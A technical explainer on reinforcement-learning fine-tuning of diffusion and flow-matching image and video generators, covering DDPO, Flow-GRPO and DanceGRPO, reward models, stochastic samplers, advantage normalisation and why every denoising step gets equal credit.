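# Assigning credit and combining rewards when diffusion models are fine-tuned by reinforcement learning

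## How is a diffusion model trained with rewards?

Diffusion models are neural networks that generate images and videos by starting with an array of random numbers and removing noise over some tens of steps. Stable Diffusion, the FLUX image models and the HunyuanVideo video model all use this method or a close relative called flow matching. Their developers first pretrain them on very large collections of captioned pictures. Since 2023, researchers have also fine-tuned such models by reinforcement learning. The model generates some pictures for a prompt, a program scores them, and an update makes the model more likely to generate pictures like the higher-scoring ones.

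### From noise to a picture

Pretraining rests on spoiling pictures in a controlled way. Take a finished image $x_0$, draw an array $\epsilon$ of Gaussian noise of the same size, and mix the two:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon .$$

The time $t$ runs from 1, where the mixture is pure noise, down to 0, where it is the finished image. In classic diffusion models, the weights $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ follow a curved schedule. Rectified flow, the usual form of flow matching, changes them linearly, so $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$.

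The network receives $x_t$, the time and the prompt $c$, and has to work out what went into the mixture. A diffusion model usually predicts the noise $\epsilon$. A flow-matching model predicts the velocity $v = \epsilon - x_0$, the rate at which the mixture changes as $t$ grows. (Authors disagree on the direction of the clock. Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026), in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, put the noise at 0, so their velocity has the opposite sign.) In both cases the training loss is a squared error, which for velocity reads

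$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| (\epsilon - x_0) - v_\theta(x_t, t, c) \big\|^2 ,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. Each update needs a picture, a random time and a draw of noise. It never runs the generator from start to finish.

Most of these models work on a compressed encoding of the picture, which a separate decoder expands into pixels at the end. The mathematics is nearly the same for video, but the array is larger. For example, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) turned HunyuanVideo into an image generator in *DanceGRPO* by cutting its number of encoded frames to one.

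A half-finished state together with the network's output is enough to compute a guess at the finished image. Solving the mixing equation for $x_0$ gives

$$\hat{x}_0 = x_t - t\, v_\theta(x_t,t,c) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t\, \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)}{\alpha_t},$$

the first for a network that predicts velocity, the second for one that predicts noise. Suppose a single pixel has the clean value 0.8 and the noise there is −0.4. Halfway through, at $t = 0.5$, the mixture is 0.2. The true velocity is −1.2, and 0.2 − 0.5 × (−1.2) gives back 0.8. This $\hat{x}_0$ is the predicted clean image. It costs one application of the network, and the decoder can turn it into something a person or a program can look at.

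Early in generation, the predicted clean image is inaccurate. The prediction that minimises squared error is an average over the pictures compatible with the current state, and a state that is nearly all noise is compatible with an enormous number of pictures, so the average is blurry. Generation takes many steps because the prediction sharpens only as $t$ falls. To get from time $t$ to a slightly smaller time $s$, the flow-matching sampler sets $x_s = x_t - (t-s)\,v_\theta(x_t,t,c)$, which amounts to mixing the predicted clean image and the predicted noise again in the proportions for $s$. It then applies the network to $x_s$. Each application of the network is one denoising step, and the sequence of states is a trajectory.

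This kind of sampler is deterministic after the first draw of noise. It is called ODE sampling because it is described by an ordinary differential equation. Other samplers add a little fresh Gaussian noise at every step and correct for it, so they are described by a stochastic differential equation (SDE sampling). The choice between the two is essential for reinforcement learning, though for generating images it is largely a matter of speed and taste.

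### What pretraining leaves out

The squared error does not measure the faults a user would complain about, so a model may be an excellent denoiser and still draw three wolves when the prompt asked for four. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow-matching model, on GenEval, an automatic test of whether an image contains the right objects. The model passes 63% of all cases, but only 50% of those on counting and 24% of those on relative position. The paper also reports 59% accuracy at rendering requested text.

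A pretrained diffusion model imitates its training pictures, including the mediocre ones. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2024) lists wrong compositions, unappealing images and exaggerated social stereotypes among the results of learning from web-scale collections. Prompts also can't control properties that captions don't mention, such as file size, an example used in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023). Bringing the pretraining objective closer to the true likelihood of the data would not obviously help, since such objectives have often produced worse-looking images, according to the same paper. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (Liang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a survey, describes similar problems in video and 3D content, where the training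 loss also leaves out physical plausibility.

Developers also collect better pictures and train on them with the old loss, but this takes a lot of labour, and someone has to find or make examples of what the model can't yet do. Scoring an existing picture is usually much easier.

### Where the scores come from

A reward model is a program or trained network that gives a finished image a numerical score, usually based on the prompt as well as the image. Learned preference scores come from human judgments. PickScore was trained to predict people's choices between pairs of images made from the same prompt, and Liu and colleagues describe its single score as covering both visual quality and agreement with the prompt. ImageReward was trained on 137,000 pairs judged by experts, with prompts from real users. HPSv2.1 is another network fine-tuned on human ratings. The older LAION aesthetics predictor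 is a simple linear model fitted to 176,000 human ratings, and it scores the image without using the prompt.

The CLIP score measures how well an image matches a caption. CLIP uses two networks, one for captions and one for images, to turn each input into a list of numbers, and the score is higher when the two lists are closer together. Zhang and colleagues preferred ImageReward as a training signal because it agrees with human judgment better than CLIP does.

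Rule-based checks leave taste out of it. The GenEval reward runs an object detector over the image and compares what it finds with the prompt. For counting, the version that Liu and colleagues used is

$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|}{N_{\text{ref}}},$$

so three giraffes where the prompt asked for four earn 0.75. For position and colour, the right number of objects earns part of the reward and the right arrangement or colour the rest. For rendered text, optical character recognition (OCR) reads the image, and the reward is $\max(1 - N_e/N_{\text{ref}},\, 0)$, with $N_e$ the number of single-character edits needed to reach the requested string and $N_{\text{ref}}$ its length. A sign that reads "OPFN" for "OPEN" also gets 0.75. These checks are precise about what they measure, and what they measure is narrow: a hideous image with four giraffes in it scores 1.

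Black and colleagues had LLaVA, a model that takes in images and writes text, describe each generated picture, and then scored how well the description covered the prompt. Video models need additional scores, especially for motion.

Some of these rewards are differentiable, meaning that one can compute how a small change in each pixel would alter the score. *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, a 2024 survey, lists ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 as examples. With such a reward, one can train the generator without reinforcement learning by backpropagating the gradient through it. This takes a lot of memory, especially for video, and it doesn't work for object counts or edit distances, which stay flat under small changes and then jump. Reinforcement learning can use these rewards too, because it needs only the score and not its gradient.

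### Denoising as a chain of decisions

Nobody can compute the probability of a picture $x_0$ under a diffusion model, because it is an integral over the countless trajectories that could have produced the picture. Training therefore can't simply raise each picture's probability in proportion to its reward.

Black and colleagues got round this with a method they call denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO). Instead of treating the picture as one big action, they treat each denoising step as a small one. Let the sampler visit the times $1 = t_0 > t_1 > \dots > t_N = 0$. Then:

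- the state is the prompt, the current time and the current noisy image, $(c, t_n, x_{t_n})$;
- the action is the next, slightly cleaner image, $x_{t_{n+1}}$;
- the policy is the generator itself, seen as the distribution $p_\theta(x_{t_{n+1}} \mid x_{t_n}, c)$ from which SDE sampling draws that image;
- the reward is zero at every step except the last, where it is $r(x_0, c)$.

When a diffusion model is fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, the next state is the action itself, so all the randomness after the starting noise comes from the policy. Reinforcement learning usually also involves an environment that responds to the action in some unknown way, like an opponent in a game. Without such an environment, each step has a simple distribution, a Gaussian whose mean $\mu_\theta$ comes from the network and whose spread $\eta_n$ the sampler fixes in advance. Its log-probability is exact and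 takes one application of the network to compute.

The training rule follows in a few lines. Write $\tau = (x_{t_0}, \dots, x_{t_N})$ for a trajectory. The quantity to maximise is the expected reward $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[r(x_0,c)]$ over prompts and trajectories. The parameters $\theta$ enter only through the probability of each trajectory, and the gradient of any probability $p$ equals $p$ times the gradient of $\log p$, so

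$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_c \int r(x_0,c)\, \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\tau \mid c)\, d\tau = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x_0,c)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau \mid c) \,\big].$$

The reward function itself is never differentiated. The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its starting noise times the probabilities of its steps, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The starting noise doesn't depend on $\theta$ and drops out:

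$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(x_0,c) \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t_{n+1}} \mid x_{t_n}, c) \Big].$$

This is the basic policy gradient, and nearly all later work on the subject modifies some part of it. Write the sampled step as $x_{t_{n+1}} = \mu_\theta + \eta_n z_n$, where $z_n$ is the fresh noise drawn by the sampler. Because the step is Gaussian, the gradient of its log-probability is $z_n/\eta_n$ backpropagated through the network that computed $\mu_\theta$. After a picture with a positive reward, the update shifts the mean of every step slightly toward the noise drawn at that step, and after one with a negative reward it shifts each mean away. If the sampler adds no noise, $\eta_n = 0$ and this gradient is undefined. Flow-matching models ordinarily use ODE sampling, which adds no noise, so they need a different sampler before they can be trained this way.

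Raw rewards make a poor multiplier. In the tests of Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PRDP*, Stable Diffusion v1.4 averages about 0.22 on PickScore. If every sample scores somewhere near that, every multiplier is positive, and the update reinforces all accidents, good and bad, to nearly the same degree. One may subtract from the reward any baseline that doesn't depend on the actions taken. The expected gradient stays the same, because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero, and its variance can fall a great deal. What remains is the advantage: how much better the sample did than expected. Black and colleagues kept a running mean and standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt and normalised with those. (The group-relative methods that came later take both figures from a batch of samples for the same prompt.)

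Black and colleagues also wanted to make several updates from each batch of pictures. After the first update, the pictures come from a slightly outdated policy, so each term in the sum is multiplied by an importance ratio, which is the probability of the step under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. This correction becomes unreliable when the two policies differ too much, so the researchers removed the incentive to move the ratio more than 0.0001 from 1, a far tighter limit than is usual elsewhere in reinforcement learning.

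### What DDPO achieved

The experiments were small by later standards. Black and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4, with 50 denoising steps per image, on prompts about animals. One reward favored small files after JPEG compression and another favored large ones, and the prompts for both were the names of 398 animals. For the LAION aesthetic score, the prompts were 45 common animals, and for agreement with the prompt, they were the same 45 animals combined with three activities, such as playing chess. A run of 50,000 images took around four hours on a pod of Google's TPU chips.

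The model learned what the rewards measured. When rewarded for small files, it dropped backgrounds and smoothed what was left, and when rewarded for aesthetic score, it moved from photographs to artistic drawings. Black and colleagues compared methods on three rewards (the two file-size tasks and aesthetics). On all three, DDPO beat reward-weighted regression, which treats the whole picture as one action and reweights the ordinary pretraining loss by reward. The comparison is confounded because DDPO drew 256 samples per round and reward-weighted regression drew 10,000, so DDPO trained on more up-to-date pictures. When Black and colleagues varied the sampling schedule for reward-weighted regression, more frequent sampling helped only up to a point, and the method still did worse than DDPO.

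The pretrained model never successfully drew "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would have provided no reward to learn from. Results for the prompt still improved, evidently because training on the other prompts carried over. Some of the gains also extended to animals, objects and activities that were not in training.

When the model was trained to make images that match their prompts, nearly all its images turned cartoonish, although no reward was designed to produce that style. The model trained to make images with large file sizes produced pure noise when training went on long enough, an early case of reward hacking. Black and colleagues had no general remedy. The pictures they show are best cases, because they picked by hand the last version of each model before it began to deteriorate.

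### The trouble with scale

A useful image generator has to handle any prompt, and 398 prompts is a small set. Deng and colleagues at Google tested DDPO on a smaller set and a much larger one. On 45 prompts it worked well, raising HPSv2 from 0.286 to 0.340, close to the 0.347 of their own method, but on more than 100,000 prompts its training became unstable and it failed.

The per-prompt baseline is one plausible cause. The large run drew 64 prompts in each of 1,000 rounds, or 64,000 draws from a pool of over 100,000, so a typical prompt came up once or not at all. That is too few for a useful running average for each prompt. The alternative is to normalise rewards across the whole batch, regardless of prompt, but this introduces a bias. A mediocre picture for an easy prompt can score above the batch average while a good picture for a hard prompt scores below it, and the update then reinforces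 the mediocre one.

Yet Zhang and colleagues, at Pinterest and MIT, succeeded at this with essentially the same policy gradient on about 1.5 million prompts. Their average ImageReward score rose from 0.17 to 0.85, and human raters preferred the new model's images to the original's 80.3% of the time. Training took about twelve hours on 128 large GPUs, and the objective included the original pretraining loss to keep the model from drifting. Some constraint like this seems to matter. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) used DDPO as a baseline on 1,600 prompts and reports that a penalty for moving away from the original model prevented divergence and an early collapse in reward.

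The common claim that DDPO does not scale is too strong. Xue and colleagues put its limit at under 100 prompts, but Black and colleagues had already used more than that. Most reports of failure also come from people presenting a replacement, who have little reason to tune the old method carefully. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that plain DDPO is fragile and needs large batches and an anchor to work on open-ended prompts. It may do even worse on flow-matching models. When Xue and colleagues put DDPO's objective into an SDE sampler for rectified flow, training diverged every time.

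Better baselines and bigger batches make the gradient estimate less noisy, but they don't change two of its features. The first is that the reward sits outside the sum in the formula, so all fifty steps of a trajectory receive the same multiplier, whether a step determined the number of wolves in the image or only touched up their fur. The resulting errors average out over enough samples. They mostly don't over the few samples that are practical to generate, so the first question is which denoising steps contributed to the reward.

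The reward $r$ is also a single number. Black and colleagues trained for one reward at a time. Zhang and colleagues trained one model for human preference, object composition and a balance of skin tones, but they used separate prompts for each objective and updated the model on one objective at a time. Deng and colleagues added up PickScore, HPSv2 and an aesthetic score with weights of 10, 2 and 0.05. Those weights have to reflect how much each quality matters and also correct for different scales, since PickScore is near 0.2 and the aesthetic score is near 6. The weights were set by hand, and a picture that gains on one score while losing on another still gets a single number. The second question is how training should handle several rewards.

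## How does group-relative policy optimisation work on diffusion and flow models?

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) began as a way to train language models, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used it to make its models better at mathematics. Older methods in the same family train a second network to predict the reward and use its prediction as a baseline. Instead of training that network, GRPO generates several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. This suits image generators because the baseline for a prompt comes entirely from the current batch, so it works even when a prompt comes up only once, as prompts in a large collection typically do.

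Two teams adapted GRPO to image generators in May 2025. Liu and colleagues introduced Flow-GRPO, and Xue and colleagues, at ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong, introduced DanceGRPO. The two methods work in largely the same way.

### Adding noise to the sampler

An ODE sampler always produces the same picture from a given starting noise, so the policy puts all its probability on a single next state. The log-probability of that state isn't a finite number. After even the slightest change to the network, the old next state has probability density zero, so there is no usable importance ratio. The sampler also doesn't explore during denoising. Different starting noises still give different pictures, but when one happens to give a good picture, that doesn't show which denoising step to make more likely.

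The sampler therefore has to add fresh noise at each step. Noise alone would leave every state noisier than the network expects at that time, and the picture would come out spoiled. Flow-GRPO uses a stochastic differential equation with a correction for this:

$$dx_t = \Big[\, v_\theta(x_t,t,c) + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta(x_t,t,c)\big) \Big]\,dt + \sigma_t\, dw .$$

Here $w$ is Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of adding independent Gaussian noise, and $\sigma_t$ sets the strength of the noise. This $\sigma_t$ is different from the mixing weight of the same name in classic diffusion models. Time runs from 1 down to 0, so $dt$ is negative. When $\sigma_t = 0$, the equation reduces to the ODE.

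The term with $\sigma_t^2$ is the drift correction. Substituting $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$ and $v = \epsilon - x_0$ into the round brackets gives $\epsilon$, so the bracketed expression is the network's estimate of the noise in the current state. Each step removes a little more of that noise than the ODE would and replaces it with fresh noise.

The amounts follow from how noise spreads a probability distribution. Let $p_t$ be the distribution of states at time $t$. Fresh noise changes it at the rate $\tfrac12\sigma_t^2\nabla^2 p_t$, which equals $\nabla\cdot(\tfrac12\sigma_t^2\, p_t \nabla\log p_t)$. Adding a velocity of $\tfrac12\sigma_t^2\nabla\log p_t$ in the direction of sampling, which moves states toward denser regions, exactly cancels this change. For rectified flow, $\nabla\log p_t$ equals minus the average noise given $x_t$, divided by $t$, and substituting this gives the correction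 above. If the network is accurate and the steps are short, the distribution at every time is the same as under the ODE. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026), a survey that counts over 200 papers in this line of work, gives the equation without the correction, and that version doesn't preserve the ODE's distributions.

A computer takes finite steps. For a step from $t$ to a smaller time $s$, with $h = t - s$, the next state has a Gaussian distribution:

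$$p_\theta(x_s \mid x_t, c) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta,\ \sigma_t^2 h\, I\big), \qquad \mu_\theta = x_t - h\Big[ v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)v_\theta\big)\Big].$$

Its log-probability is $-\|x_s-\mu_\theta\|^2/(2\sigma_t^2 h)$ plus a constant that doesn't depend on the network. Flow-GRPO sets $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$ with $a = 0.7$, so the noise is strong early and fades to nothing. (The formula is infinite at $t=1$, and an implementation has to treat the first step separately.)

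The earlier pixel, with clean value 0.8 and noise −0.4, has value 0.2 at $t = 0.5$. A step of 0.1 under the ODE brings it to 0.32. Under the SDE, $\sigma_t$ is 0.7 at this time, and the correction moves the mean to about 0.34. The sampler then adds noise with standard deviation $0.7\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.22$. Over such a long step, the correction doesn't exactly offset the added noise, so even with a perfect network the total noise level is about 0.415 instead of the scheduled 0.4.

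### One training iteration

An iteration starts with a batch of prompts. For each prompt, the current network, with parameters $\theta_{\text{old}}$, generates a group of $G$ pictures by SDE sampling, and the program stores all the intermediate states. Flow-GRPO uses groups of 24. The reward model scores the finished pictures, and picture $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)} .$$

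Suppose four pictures receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.224, and the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The update makes the trajectories of the better two pictures more likely and those of the worse two less likely. As in DDPO, all denoising steps of a trajectory share one multiplier, here $A_i$, which makes the signal noisy.

Strictly, the baseline subtracted from a picture's reward shouldn't depend on that picture, but the group mean includes the picture's own reward. This does little harm because it only scales the expected gradient by $(G-1)/G$, where $G$ is the group size. For a group of 24, that reduces the gradient by about 4%.

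For each stored step, the program then computes the importance ratio. With $\eta_n = \sigma_{t_n}\sqrt{t_n - t_{n+1}}$ for the spread of step $n$, and both Gaussians equally wide, it reduces to

$$\rho_{i,n}(\theta) = \frac{p_\theta(x^i_{t_{n+1}} \mid x^i_{t_n}, c)}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(x^i_{t_{n+1}} \mid x^i_{t_n}, c)} = \exp\!\left( \frac{\|x^i_{t_{n+1}}-\mu_{\text{old}}\|^2 - \|x^i_{t_{n+1}}-\mu_\theta\|^2}{2\eta_n^2} \right).$$

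If the sampler draws 0.56 for the example pixel, the draw is one standard deviation above the mean of 0.34. An update that raises the mean by 0.01 then gives a ratio of 1.045, so that draw becomes 4.5% more likely. In the last of ten equal steps, the noise is a third as wide, and the same change in the mean gives a ratio of 1.13 for a draw one standard deviation above the mean. For a whole picture, the exponent in the ratio is the sum of the exponents for all its entries.

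Each denoising step of each picture then contributes one term,

$$L_{i,n} = \min\big(\rho_{i,n}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,n},1-\kappa,1+\kappa)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{i,n},$$

and the quantity to maximise, $J(\theta)$, is the average of these terms over all steps, pictures and prompts.

The clip function limits the ratio to between $1-\kappa$ and $1+\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is chosen by the developers. The objective stops growing once the ratio rises above $1+\kappa$ if $A_i$ is positive, or falls below $1-\kappa$ if $A_i$ is negative. In the first update from a fresh batch, all ratios equal 1, so the gradient is the plain policy gradient with the advantage in place of the raw reward. Clipping affects only later updates from the same batch. On flow models, it restrains those updates less evenly than intended because the ratio behaves differently from one sampling step to the next.

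The last term is the KL penalty, with weight $\beta$. It compares each step's distribution with that of a frozen copy of the original model. Since both are Gaussians with the same spread, the divergence has a simple form:

$$D_{i,n} = \frac{\|\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2}{2\eta_n^2} = \frac{h}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_t}+\frac{\sigma_t(1-t)}{2t}\right)^{\!2}\|v_\theta - v_{\text{ref}}\|^2 .$$

The penalty is a weighted squared difference between the velocities that the two networks predict. Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.04 for object composition and text rendering and to 0.01 for PickScore. When they left the penalty out, the model reached similar rewards but lost either image quality or variety.

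Gradient ascent on $J$ then updates the network. Flow-GRPO trains only a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a set of small matrices added to the existing weights. The program then discards the pictures and uses the updated network to generate the next batch.

Discarding trajectories after use wastes compute, since generating them takes up much of the computation and Flow-GRPO can take thousands of GPU hours. *OP-GRPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps high-reward trajectories and mixes them into later groups, and it matches Flow-GRPO's final performance in about 34% of the training steps. But the old trajectories come from an older network, and near the end of denoising the Gaussians are so narrow that the ratio between the two networks' probabilities becomes enormous or tiny. OP-GRPO therefore leaves the last steps of old trajectories out of training.

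### When the scores hardly differ

Now suppose the four pictures earn 0.500, 0.502, 0.504 and 0.506. The standard deviation and the distances from the mean are both a hundred times smaller than before, so the advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. These small differences in reward therefore push the network as strongly as when the best picture scored four times as much as the worst.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards makes the squared advantages average 1, so every prompt carries about the same weight in the update, however much its pictures' rewards differ. The exception is a group whose rewards are all identical, where the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. This often happens when a task is too hard for any picture to succeed.

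Dividing by the standard deviation is still useful because the same learning rate can then work for PickScore, which varies by hundredths, and text accuracy, which ranges from 0 to 1. It also gives rare successes more weight. If one picture in 24 earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the successful one has an advantage of about 4.8 and each failure about −0.2.

A small difference in reward is real when the reward is an exact check, such as counting giraffes, but it may be only model error when the reward comes from a learned preference model. Such models often give nearly equal scores to similar images generated from the same prompt, and the gradient magnifies these small differences because it is inversely proportional to the scores' standard deviation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call the result an illusory advantage. They blame it for images that became oversaturated when they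 trained on HPSv2 and unnaturally dark when they trained on UnifiedReward, another learned scorer.

Wang and colleagues replace the score with a win rate. A second model compares the pictures of a group in pairs, and a picture's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Normalisation still magnifies small differences, however. If the comparisons put four pictures in a consistent order, the win rates are 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, which again normalise to −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, no matter how alike the pictures are. Any benefit therefore has to come from judging more accurately which picture is better. They argue that pairwise comparison is more reliable for similar pictures, and they report better agreement with prompts and less reward hacking.

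*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes how advantages are normalised. It shows that dividing by each prompt's standard deviation gives a biased estimate of the true advantage, and that the estimate is most inflated when the prompt's rewards vary least. The proposed method subtracts the group mean, raises the size of the difference to a power above 1 while keeping its sign, and divides by a standard deviation taken over the whole batch. A prompt whose images receive nearly equal rewards then has little influence. With the same rewards and settings, FLUX.1-dev scored 0.67 on GenEval under this method and 0.54 under DanceGRPO, but Stable Diffusion v1.4 scored only 0.53 and 0.51. These comparisons change the divisor and the exponent together, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from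 replacing the group's standard deviation.

### What Flow-GRPO achieved

Liu and colleagues trained separate versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards, at 512 × 512 pixels, with 24 NVIDIA A800 GPUs. The version trained on object composition improved from 63% to 95% on GenEval, where GPT-4o scores 84%. It passed 95% of the counting cases and 99% of the relative position cases, which were the original model's two weakest categories. The second version's accuracy at rendering requested text rose from 59% to 92%. The third version was trained on PickScore, and its score (multiplied by 100) rose from 21.7 to 23.3.

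The 95% comes from the same kind of automatic check that supplied the reward, on prompts built like the training prompts, so it shows that the method can optimise a reward but not whether the skill carries over. Other tests show that it does to a fair extent. A model trained on 60 classes of object improved from 64% to 90% on 20 unseen classes. After training on two to four objects, a model drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. On T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with quite different objects and relations, the score for spatial layout rose from 0.285 to 0.545 and the score for numbers from 0.593 to 0.675, while the score for texture fell by 0.01.

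In the same experiments, Flow-GRPO also beat reward-weighted regression, fine-tuning on the best picture of each group, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of a better and a worse picture. All the methods used the same group size. DPO with regularly refreshed training pictures came second.

Much of the method's practical appeal comes from training on pictures generated in fewer steps. The finished model uses 40 ODE steps, but the training pictures are generated with only 10 SDE steps. These have drifting colours and blurred details, but this matters little because all the pictures in a group are affected and the advantage depends only on how they compare. Using 10 steps instead of 40 made training more than four times faster on all three tasks, with the same final reward. Cutting to 5 brought no reliable further gain and sometimes slowed training down.

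### How much noise to add

The noise level determines how much the images in a group can differ, and therefore how much the model can learn from comparing them. On text rendering, Flow-GRPO learned slowly at a noise level of $a = 0.1$ and faster as $a$ rose to 0.7. Raising it to 1.0 made no further difference. At values well above 1.0, the images degraded badly, every reward was zero and training failed. Xue and colleagues report a similar pattern for FLUX. Training got worse when they lowered the noise level from 0.3, and above 0.3 the trained model sometimes produced noisy images.

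Training with an SDE and then generating with an ODE is risky because the drift correction keeps the two samplers in agreement only as long as the network's noise estimate is right for the distribution that the network itself generates. Reward training scores only the finished picture and may break this condition. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (Sheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proves an upper limit on the resulting difference in reward. For strong noise, this limit grows with the square of the noise level.

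The difference between the two samplers was small in their experiments. They trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 on PickScore with DDPO, using 1.2 times the standard amount of noise, and tracked several scores under both samplers. The gap in ImageReward was 0.16 before training and 0.02 after 1,400 updates, shortly before the rewards collapsed. In theory there should be no gap before training, so the finite number of sampling steps probably accounts for most of the 0.16. Some extra noise in training also seems to help the ODE sampler. After 200 updates on ImageReward, its average score was 0.84 with standard noise, 0.92 with 1.2 times as much and 0.77 with 1.5 times. When Sheng and colleagues trained on PickScore, the same three settings gave almost indistinguishable results, so 1.2 is hardly the best setting in general.

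### How DanceGRPO differs

DanceGRPO covers both classic diffusion and flow matching, and it includes video. For flow models, its SDE is the same as Flow-GRPO's with a different choice of $\sigma_t$. The main settings are these:

| | Flow-GRPO | DanceGRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Generators | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Stable Diffusion v1.4, FLUX.1-dev, HunyuanVideo, SkyReels-I2V |
| Samples per prompt | 24 | 12 |
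| Starting noise in a group | different for each sample | the same for all |
| Noise level | $0.7\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$ | 0.3 |
| Denoising steps in training | 10 | 50 (Stable Diffusion), 25 (FLUX, HunyuanVideo) |
| Steps used in the update | all | a random 60% |
| KL penalty | yes | no, by default |

With these settings, Flow-GRPO adds more noise than DanceGRPO until $t$ is about 0.16, near the end of denoising, and less after that. Xue and colleagues dropped the KL penalty from DanceGRPO because it made little difference in their runs. They use a narrow clip range of 0.0001, the same as DDPO's, and make four updates from each batch.

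Samples for the same prompt share their starting noise because, when they started from different noise, training on HunyuanVideo became unstable and the model exploited its reward. This is probably because part of each sample's reward then depends on its starting noise, which no update can influence, while the advantage attributes the whole difference in reward to the denoising steps. Sharing the noise removes that source of error, but it also makes the samples more alike, so their rewards are closer together and dividing by their standard deviation magnifies the differences more.

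Classifier-free guidance also made training unstable. This common technique runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two outputs. Xue and colleagues switched it off for FLUX and HunyuanVideo, which give good samples without it. Stable Diffusion and SkyReels-I2V, which animates a given image, depend on it. For these models they trained both outputs together, which took about twice the memory, and made only one update per batch.

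On Stable Diffusion v1.4, training on HPS-v2.1 alone raised that score from 0.239 to 0.365, compared with 0.297 for DDPO and 0.357 for ReFL, which backpropagates through the reward model. The advantage over ReFL is therefore slight where a differentiable reward exists. Training FLUX on the same reward raised its HPS-v2.1 score from 0.304 to 0.372 but lowered its GenEval score from 0.659 to 0.561. Training it on both HPS-v2.1 and a CLIP reward raised GenEval to 0.687, but HPS-v2.1 to only 0.343.

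For video, the rewards came from VideoAlign, a learned scorer with separate ratings for visual quality, motion and agreement with the text. Xue and colleagues left out the text rating because it was unstable. On HunyuanVideo, visual quality rose from 4.51 to 7.03 and motion from 1.37 to 3.85, which they report as gains of 56% and 181%. Those percentages mean little, because they depend on where the scale's zero is and both ratings were also the training rewards. The human evaluation is better evidence. Artists compared outputs from before and after training on the team's own prompts, 240 for FLUX and 200 each for HunyuanVideo and SkyReels-I2V, and preferred the trained versions of all three models.

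DanceGRPO updates on a random 60% of the denoising steps to save computation. To choose that figure, Xue and colleagues trained the single-frame version of HunyuanVideo on different parts of the trajectory. The first 30% of steps, starting from pure noise, contributed far more than their share of the improvement, but training on those steps alone did worse than training on all of them.

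## Why is equal credit for every denoising step a problem?

DDPO, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO all give every denoising step of a trajectory the same advantage. Critics make two different complaints about this uniform credit. *SuperFlow* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) says that reusing one advantage for all steps "biases credit assignment". *Learning to Credit the Right Steps* (2026), which proposes its own step weights, objects that it adds unnecessary variance. Uniform credit does add variance, which averages out as the model generates more pictures, but it does not add bias, which would remain however many were generated. The size of the steps' gradients is a separate problem.

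### Why uniform credit is right on average

Let $V_n = \mathbb{E}[\,r(x_0,c) \mid x_{t_n}, c\,]$ be the expected reward of a half-finished state, averaged over all the ways the sampler might finish it. At the end of the trajectory, $V_N$ is the reward itself. The terminal reward then splits into a starting value and one change per step:

$$r(x_0,c) = V_0 + \sum_{m=0}^{N-1} (V_{m+1} - V_m).$$

Uniform credit multiplies the gradient of step $n$'s log-probability by this whole sum. The changes from earlier steps are already settled when step $n$ draws its noise, and the gradient of a log-probability averages to zero, so their products with it average to zero too. The changes from later steps average to zero whatever step $n$ did, because $V_m$ is by definition the mean of $V_{m+1}$. Only step $n$'s own change is left:

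$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t_{n+1}} \mid x_{t_n}, c) \,\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\, (V_{n+1}-V_n)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t_{n+1}} \mid x_{t_n}, c) \,\big].$$

*DIA* (Sohal, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves the same equality for robot controllers that generate movements by denoising. The equality holds for the gradient that Black and colleagues use in DDPO, which has a terminal reward and no discounting (shrinking rewards according to how far off they are). GRPO adds some bias by dividing by the group's standard deviation and by clipping, but the division affects all steps of a trajectory alike, and the first update from a fresh batch involves no clipping.

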